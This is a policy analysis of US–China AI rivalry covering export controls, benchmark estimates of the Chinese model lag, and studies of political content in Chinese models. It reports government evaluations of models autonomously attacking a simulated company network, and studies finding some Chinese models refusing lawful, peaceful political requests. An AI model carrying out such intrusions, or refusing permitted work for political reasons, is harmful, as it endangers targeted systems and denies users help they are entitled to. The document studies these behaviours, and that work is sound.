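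Rhodium's figures show how the opponents could be right. If strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, and it would have grown slowly under the transactional policy, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. The controls would have gained nothing by that date and cost American companies years of sales.

Market figures offer some support. Chinese manufacturers had 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). But Chinese companies' share would have risen even if their output had stayed the same, because the law kept Nvidia's best chips out. Total Chinese output would be better evidence, particularly if it had grown faster than China's existing plans implied. Beijing had already set up a national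 fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips.

Beijing restricted the H20 soon after the United States allowed its sale to China again, and few H200s arrived. This counts against the argument by opponents of chip controls that selling chips keeps China dependent, because if that were true, Chinese companies should have bought as many as they could. Opponents could reply that China learned from years of sudden American bans not to rely on American chips. Even so, allowing more sales now will not create much dependence if Beijing won't let companies buy the chips.

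Chinese developers still seem eager for American computing power, judging by how much they smuggle and rent. Their government may accept slower AI development for a few years to build a domestic chip industry, while the companies would rather have the best chips now. Washington could try to exploit this difference by renting out computing power that it can cut off, as in Rhodium's transactional policy, while continuing to deny China the machines for making chips. But the rented computing power would help Chinese developers during the years that supporters of strict controls consider decisive.

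Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Beijing would continue building its own industry regardless.

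## How far behind are rival countries' models, and what does the gap say about controls?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. A few tests in July showed almost no gap, while a widely used index showed a large and growing one in early December. Neither result settles whether export controls work, because the gap also depends on money, skill, copying and how fast American developers improve their models.

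### Turning test scores into months

Testers measure how far a rival country's model lags by giving many models the same tasks, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when an American model first reached the rival's score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

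CAISI adapted its scoring from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model has an ability A and each task a difficulty D, both measured in points on the same scale. CAISI assumes that a model solves a task with probability p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400)), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models tested on partly different tasks.

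On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, which means it solves the task about 9 percent of the time. On an easy task that the better model solves 99 percent of the time, the weaker one still succeeds 91 percent of the time. A test that is too easy can therefore show only a small gap between models that differ greatly in ability.

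V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 fourteen times V4's odds of solving a given task, so V4 would solve about 7 percent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

The eight-month figure is the age of the American model that V4 matches. Estimating how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model requires a forecast. In July, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) estimated both the current lag and the catch-up time in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Based on trend lines, Chinese models were about six months behind but would need about 11 months from April 2026 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, probably because that model was such a large advance. A rival can catch up faster in a single field, as Z.AI reportedly did with exploits by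 September.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

V4's lag depended heavily on the task CAISI gave it. The table gives the percentage of each test that each model got right.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 46 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 74 |
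| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 97 |

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI replies that it chose its own tests before seeing the results, and that two of them, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, are not public. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so a model that does much worse on private questions probably did better on the public ones partly because it had trained on them.

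There are reasonable objections to CAISI's method. CAISI built PortBench itself, and outsiders can't check the test because they can't see it. It ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest. It also gives equal weight to five fields, and giving more weight to science and mathematics would produce a shorter lag. The scoring formula treats ability as a single quantity, which suits a model that is equally good at everything better than one that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking. CAISI also belongs to the department that runs export controls, so it has a stake in the findings.

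Small choices in how testers run a model matter too. When CAISI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used instructions supplied by the developer, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of about six months, and one from February 2026 at hacking, a lag of about four. Z.AI had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

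In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on hacking and found a similar result. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

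The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best hacking models even then.

Based on these results, the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. V4's performance on the network suggests that it is slightly further behind than the new range. The institute gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them and because a model may stall in a long attack through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not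 tune its setup to get their best performance.

Epoch AI estimates how far models lag in general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch's index. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at three months. Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. That average is longer partly because it includes earlier years, when Chinese developers were further behind.

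Even the four-month figure depends on how the lag is calculated. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The two estimates differ because scores rise in jumps when developers release new models, so a lag measured from actual release dates may not match one calculated from a smooth trend line.

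### Was Kimi K3 level with American models?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some people thought the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven days earlier, in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a screen). Kimi K3 also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, mostly of coding and of agents that use software tools to carry out tasks.

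Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tests involved images or agents, and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. The same writer puts Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's score.

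The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in Chrome, it scored less than half the average of the leading American models and never gained full control of the target.

In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended one. Its overall hacking score is also less certain than other models'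 scores because it is based only on ExploitBench.

Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting these attacks. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is less capable at hacking. The measured gap thus overstates how much the American lead protects against this kind of misuse.

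The gap also varied by field before Kimi K3. In November 2025, CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5. On a hacking test, it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 74 percent.

News reports often give the gap as a single percentage, which hides how much it varies between tests. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called that a record low. These figures mean little unless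 we know the test, since DeepSeek V4 was 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 44 percent behind on PortBench.

### The gap at the end of 2026

In September 2026 the gap still looked small. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks each could complete. The best open model scored 3 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60 percent as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

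The gap on that index grew from 4 points in January to 18 points by 8 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, the best Chinese model had 47, and American closed models held all top ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Part of the increase came from a change in the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks and gave more weight to non-public questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth under the old version, and an article on the Chinese news site iFeng put it twelfth under the new one. The article calls the new version fairer because it tests whether a model can work alone on a difficult problem for a long time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every test is tied to the period when it was written, so a fixed set of tests is a poor measure of the gap over time.

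The change of test doesn't fully explain the growing gap, because American developers also extended their lead. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18.

It's less clear how many months that represents. If the leading score had risen 7 points a month all year, 18 points would be a lag of under three months. It almost certainly didn't rise that fast all year, so the true lag is probably longer. Still, a gap in points can widen without the lag in months growing if the leaders speed up. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That would be longer than most of 2026's measurements but within the range Epoch has seen since 2023.

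### What a lag leaves out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but developers have better unreleased ones. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic's staff had also been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If American developers keep their best models private for longer than Chinese developers do, the public gap understates the real one.

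A lag measured in months also doesn't account for price. In the British tests of July 2026, a 100-million-token attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. Buyers who could accept a slightly worse model saved a lot of money. By December that price advantage had mostly gone, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average of $1.01 per task, while Z.AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A weaker model can cost more per task if it needs many more tokens to finish.

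Testing one copy of a model also doesn't measure how many copies a country can run. Chip controls could limit that number without changing how far the country's models lag behind. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July because it was short of computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

The lag also doesn't show how much computing power went into each model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, almost as high as GPT-5's 150 the previous August. Estimates in the Epoch AI data suggest that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as many operations as training GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Supporters of chip controls can conclude that Moonshot would have done much better with more chips, while opponents can conclude that it didn't need them.

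### Does the gap show whether controls work?

In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took V4 as evidence that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working. By the same reasoning, Kimi K3's results less than three months later would have shown the controls failing, although the main chip rules were the same.

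Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation and to loopholes in the export rules, and it may well be right. But if supporters of controls treat a large gap as evidence that controls work and a small one as evidence that they need tightening, no gap could count as evidence against controls. Opponents can make the same mistake by attributing a small gap to Chinese skill and a large one to American spending. Either side would be more convincing if it said in advance what gap it expected, and by when.

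There is little data from before the controls to help show whether they changed the gap. Epoch's series on Chinese models begins in 2023, a few months after the first controls on AI chips. Chinese companies also had much less experience building these models before the controls, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the controls with several years of learning.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as to export controls. The French company Mistral could buy American chips without the restrictions that Chinese companies faced, yet its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored about 135 in the Epoch AI data. A Qwen model that Alibaba had released a week earlier scored 139, and OpenAI's o3, from April, scored 147. The margins of error for the French and Chinese models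 overlap, and this is only one comparison, but it suggests that a developer can be well behind the Americans even without export controls.

Huxiu attributes part of the recent widening of the gap to American developers' use of AI in their own research. It reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. If that speeds up American progress, the gap will grow even if nothing changes in China. Controls might still contribute to the gap, since using AI for research takes a lot of chips, but in that case they would not have slowed Chinese developers down.

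BIS's November rule on rented chips can't explain much of the December gap. It took effect less than three weeks before the index showed the 18-point difference. Developers need months to train a large model, so they did almost all the work on the index's models under the old rules.

The rule should provide better evidence during 2027, because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. If companies that rented most of their chips abroad fall further behind than those with chips at home, the rule is a likely cause. The comparison won't be perfect, since there are only a few such companies and they may find other suppliers. Records of experiments that companies cancelled for lack of chips would be better evidence, but few companies would publish them.

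Researchers could test the effect of distillation in a similar way. American developers have introduced safeguards against it at different times, and the copying campaigns concentrated on particular skills, such as coding and tool use. If Chinese progress slows mainly in those skills after the safeguards appear, distillation probably mattered a lot. If it slows equally in skills that Chinese developers never tried to copy, a shortage of chips or money is a better explanation. Neither test would show exactly how many months the controls have added to the gap, but both could rule out some current explanations for it.

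### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose controls add four months to China's lag. For software tasks, scaling01 estimates that the length of task a model can handle, measured by the time a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country four months ahead would have models that could handle tasks twice as long, and a country eight months ahead, four times as long. Such a lead matters most to people who expect AI to take over most AI research soon.

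The lead matters less to people who care about whether a rival gets a particular ability at all. A model that can find flaws in a power station's software is about as dangerous in October as it would have been in June. Commercial buyers may not care much about the lead either, once a cheaper model is good enough. Cloutier and colleagues judged in August that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its rapid growth.

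A lag of a few months is most clearly useful in computer security. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. Four months is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but not enough for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

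## What does it mean to say that a model carries a country's values, and who says so?

The claim that Chinese models carry different values from American ones can refer to three things. The first is political content, or what a government requires or forbids a model to say. The second is the moral and cultural attitudes in a model's answers, for example on religion or family duty. The third is how much a developer prioritizes safety, such as stopping the model from helping with dangerous requests. American officials and companies often switch between these meanings, although we can infer little about the others from evidence for one.

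### One request, three kinds of difference

Suppose a woman in Toronto tells a chatbot that her grandmother, who left Beijing in 1989, wants her to turn down a job abroad and stay to look after her. The woman asks what the army did in Beijing that June, whether she should take the job, and how many sleeping pills she could crush into her grandmother's tea without her noticing.

One model explains that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, advises her to take the job and refuses to help with the pills. A second gives the same advice and the same refusal but won't discuss 1989, so it differs from the first only in political content. A third describes the killings and refuses to help with the pills, but tells her that she owes it to her grandmother to stay, so it differs from the first in moral attitude. A fourth matches the first except that it works out a dose, which is a safety failure.

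Only the second model's answer suggests government influence. The fourth model's developer may have been careless, or may have tried hard to prevent such answers and failed. To judge how much the developer prioritizes safety, we would also need to know how it tests its models and whether it delays a release when a test goes badly.

These meanings are even harder to separate in Chinese documents, because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, and regulators also apply it to political content. The research centre CSET notes in its translation of a draft Chinese standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A Chinese developer could therefore truthfully report spending a lot on safety even if most of the money went to censorship.

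### How values get into a model

A model first picks up attitudes from its training text, since it learns to predict what people write. If nearly every Chinese-language article in that text describes Taiwan as a province of China, the model will tend to do the same, at least when it writes in Chinese. This can happen without the developer intending it, but the developer can also shift the balance on purpose by leaving sources out.

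Developers then pay people to compare pairs of answers. They use these choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Finally, they adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, its score is about 0.4 higher than B's. Even with this small difference, a model trained only to maximise its score would give answer A every time, and the view of the other 40 percent would disappear from its answers. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the model, which preserves some variety.

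Some developers also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. This method gives a lot of influence to the few people who write the principles.

Filters are programs separate from the model that block a request or an answer, using a list of banned words or a small model that detects forbidden topics. They usually run on the provider's computers, so people who download the weights don't get them. A chatbot app may therefore refuse a question that the same model answers on a private machine.

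Laws influence a model through these other methods, by making the developer exclude certain texts, give raters certain instructions or install filters.

### How Americans make the case

In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration said America needed "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become global standards in business and research. The plan never lists those values, but it stresses free speech and tells CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, so "values" here mostly means political content.

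OpenAI had offered a definition four months earlier in a letter to the White House. The company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), contrasted "democratic AI" with the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party. He named three democratic principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or threaten other states. Only the second has much to do with the model itself, since the others concern how companies compete and how governments behave.

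Lehane also wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property, and attributed this to the Party's attitude towards American intellectual property. He treated a finding about safety as evidence of ideology. It seems more likely that DeepSeek put less work into getting its models to refuse such requests, since the Party has no obvious reason to want a chatbot that helps with identity fraud.

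Anthropic argues that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. In *2028* (2026), it mainly fears that AI will let the Chinese government carry out surveillance and repression with fewer people. That danger hardly depends on a model's opinions. Anthropic's own example, facial recognition in Xinjiang, uses systems that have no opinions. A model's values would matter if they led it to refuse such work. Anthropic does predict that, if America keeps a large lead, democratic values will shape the leading systems and make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights.

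In Congress, the argument is often about dependence on Chinese suppliers. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, wants to keep "tools built to serve authoritarian interests" out of government systems, as Lovelace (2025) reports in *Lawmakers Aim to Wall Off Chinese AI from U.S. Government Agencies*. In November 2026 the chairmen of that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that a company adopting a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". That is probably true, but a company can't learn from it which of those choices will affect its business. For example, how a model answers questions about Taiwan will rarely matter to a food delivery service that uses it to sort customer complaints. The committees also worry about differences in behaviour and security that ordinary tests may miss, which would matter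 more to such a company.

Some members of Congress do not treat American and Chinese aims as irreconcilable. Seventeen senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on guardrails and global standards for advanced AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

### Restricting American models and spreading them

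People use the argument about values to justify both keeping American models from China and spreading them elsewhere. Lehane would bar China and a few countries aligned with it from "democratic AI systems" while helping as many other countries as possible adopt them. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that it "matters enormously" whether AI systems with democratic or authoritarian values set the global standard. He pointed to Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and supported spreading American models, chips and data centres abroad.

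Senator Tom Cotton combined the two policies in a July 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary. He asked for tighter export controls, more limits on government contractors' use of Chinese models, and a strategy to make American technology the global standard, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill, likewise say it would keep AI from adversaries' militaries and speed up exports to allies (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

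The two policies are compatible for closed models but conflict for the open models that the White House wants to promote, because China can download those too. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. Lehane also wanted open models to be readily available in friendly countries. He suggested that any controls on weights should balance protecting American technology against getting other countries to use American models.

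A model's values are also an odd reason to withhold it from China. If a model passes its values on to its users, ordinary Chinese people are the users American officials should most want to reach. Preventing military and intelligence use is a better reason, and a model's political opinions matter much less for those uses.

### What China requires

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August, require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. Many Americans would endorse most of the words on that list. The prohibitions are more revealing. A model may not produce content that incites subversion of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article also bans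 discrimination and protects privacy and intellectual property.

A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, fix the problem (for example, by retraining the model), and report it to the authorities. The measures also let regulators block foreign services that break the rules.

The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. Read literally, they exempt a company that develops a model there and offers it only to foreigners.

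A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), turns these general duties into tests. It took effect in November 2025. The developer writes a bank of questions for each test, and an assessor draws a sample from it.

| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
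| Answers avoid the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under socialist core values, including separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest concern business misconduct, personal rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers. The main question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others. These minimums account for 1,130 of the bank's 2,000 questions, and the developer can divide the rest as it likes.

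Developers must also sample the text from each website or other training source, and they may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. The standard's suggested methods include a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which developers update every week.

The permitted questions include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model has to answer many of these acceptably, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything about China. The developer also can't rely entirely on filters, because the 90 percent requirement applies to the model's own output before any other program processes it. Both rules push developers to change the weights, which foreigners can download if the model is open.

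The standard is a recommendation, and companies normally run the tests themselves. But *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explanation of the 2024 draft by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, reports that regulators also test models before approving them and that provincial offices often ask for higher scores. NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and having the model refuse at least 97 percent of the forbidden ones. Enforcement is probably weaker for training text, since a company could hide what it used.

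An earlier technical document also told developers to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help create biological weapons. The authorities left that passage out of the 2024 draft, and none of the 31 risks in the final standard specifically covers those dangers.

### American demands and American disagreements

The US government also tries to influence what models say. Computer Weekly reports that in July 2025, on the day the White House released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order against "woke" AI that calls for language models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Under the plan, federal agencies should buy advanced models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and a government standards institute is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

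These demands are much weaker than China's. A developer that ignores them may lose federal contracts but can still sell its model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that breaks the content rules may have to suspend its service. Federal purchasing could still affect ordinary users, because adjusting one model for everyone may be cheaper than maintaining a separate version for the government.

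The changes to the guide also show how unsettled "American values" are. The institute published it in January 2023, under President Biden, and two and a half years later the Trump administration objected to parts of it. Americans disagree about abortion, guns and religion, and no single set of answers would represent them all. Chinese people also disagree with one another, although censorship makes this harder to see. The two governments' positions don't always match the stereotypes. China's standard has developers test for nine kinds of discrimination, while the White House wanted diversity taken out of the institute's guide. A model can avoid discriminatory answers without promoting diversity, but one that passes China's discrimination tests could easily strike an American official as "woke".

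Some critics doubt the motives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Internet Governance Project (2025) accuses OpenAI of presenting protectionism as a defence of democracy, and The Intercept (2026) notes that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of Anthropic. Both companies have a commercial interest in the policies they recommend, but neither objection is evidence about the output of American or Chinese models.

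### How Chinese officials describe their aims

Chinese officials present their AI policy abroad as help with development. The 2023 measures call for international cooperation "in an equal and mutually beneficial way", and the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, from the same year, opposes drawing ideological lines. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Beijing has since offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and has set up an international AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai.

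Sharma suspects that this generosity will make other countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. She is worried about commercial and political leverage, which China could gain even if its models expressed no political views.

At home, though, Chinese officials treat a model's answers as a political matter. When a developer trains a model to satisfy China's rules and then publishes the weights, some of the rules' effects spread abroad. This weakens the argument officials could make that each country may set its own rules and that China's apply only within its borders.

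## Do Chinese models show different political and moral values when tested?

Chinese models differ clearly from American ones on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as Taiwan's status and protests in Chinese cities. They differ much less on general moral questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable. In a comparison of twenty models, both groups answered those questions more like Americans than like Chinese people.

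### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and Human Rights Watch reports. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

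When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

A weak model might also refuse to answer or make things up, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, where the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. They also repeated the questions in English. If the Chinese models only reflected gaps in censored Chinese text, this should have removed most of the difference, but switching languages had a much smaller effect than the model's country of origin. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before China's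 content rules took effect in August 2023. That suggests the rules matter, though a single model is weak evidence.

Most users will rarely run into these refusals. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counted 18 refusals (0.08 percent) in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about company filings. One filing, by the clothing company Ralph Lauren, mentioned that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business.

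### Changing only the place

Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model refuses because of political control or general caution. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore changed only the place named in a request. They wrote 216 requests about 18 policies, such as pension reform and voter identification. Each request supported or opposed the government's policy, and asked for help either with organising a lawful, peaceful action or with research and writing that the user would do alone. The table gives the percentage of requests in English that each group of models refused.

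| Models | Chinese cities | Foreign cities | Invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86 | 24 | 29 |
| Four American | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small open-weight | 37 | 22 | 22 |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the researchers substituted Chinese cities.

The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people and 33 percent of requests to write alone. Opposition to the government had a smaller effect, raising the refusal rate by 15 percentage points. The models even refused 54 percent of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 24 percent of requests to write in its favour. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left a lot of criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together.

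They were less selective than the censors, however. They refused 42 percent of requests that opposed the government without involving anyone else. This wasn't because they confused criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95 percent of the solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation. (The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some requests.)

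Liu and colleagues also compared how models handle requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election or staging a coup, and equally harmful non-political requests. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests, but with only eight models this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). This difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently is much stronger than the evidence that they treat politics in general differently.

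### Claims critical of China

Chinese models also differ from one another. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked nineteen models to write social media posts promoting 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. For comparison, they included 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. They worded each request in four ways, all in English. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of requests where the model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

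| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

Ten of the nineteen models dropped by less than 10 points or not at all, and GLM-5.2 was the only Chinese model among them. OpenAI's models dropped by 12 to 18 points, perhaps because any claim about repression is more contentious than one about the Olympics. The other three Chinese models dropped by 55 to 78 points, which is too much to explain that way.

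Part of Kimi K3's drop came from a filter on Moonshot's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. But even if the model had written all 55 posts, it would have fulfilled about 52 percent of the requests, still far below its 88 percent on uncontroversial claims.

In a narrower test in February 2026, a member of Taiwan's legislature asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English (Ko, 2026, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*). To pass a question, a model had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid phrases that Beijing uses to claim the island. All six Chinese models failed the test overall, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages.

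The pass mark was strict, though. Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini answered every question to Ko's satisfaction, and the French model Mistral Large 3 scored lower than China's MiniMax M2. A model could fail for calling Taiwan's status disputed without affirming Taiwan's sovereignty. The test therefore measured whether models agreed with one side of the dispute as well as whether they repeated the other side's claims. Ko also did most of the scoring alone.

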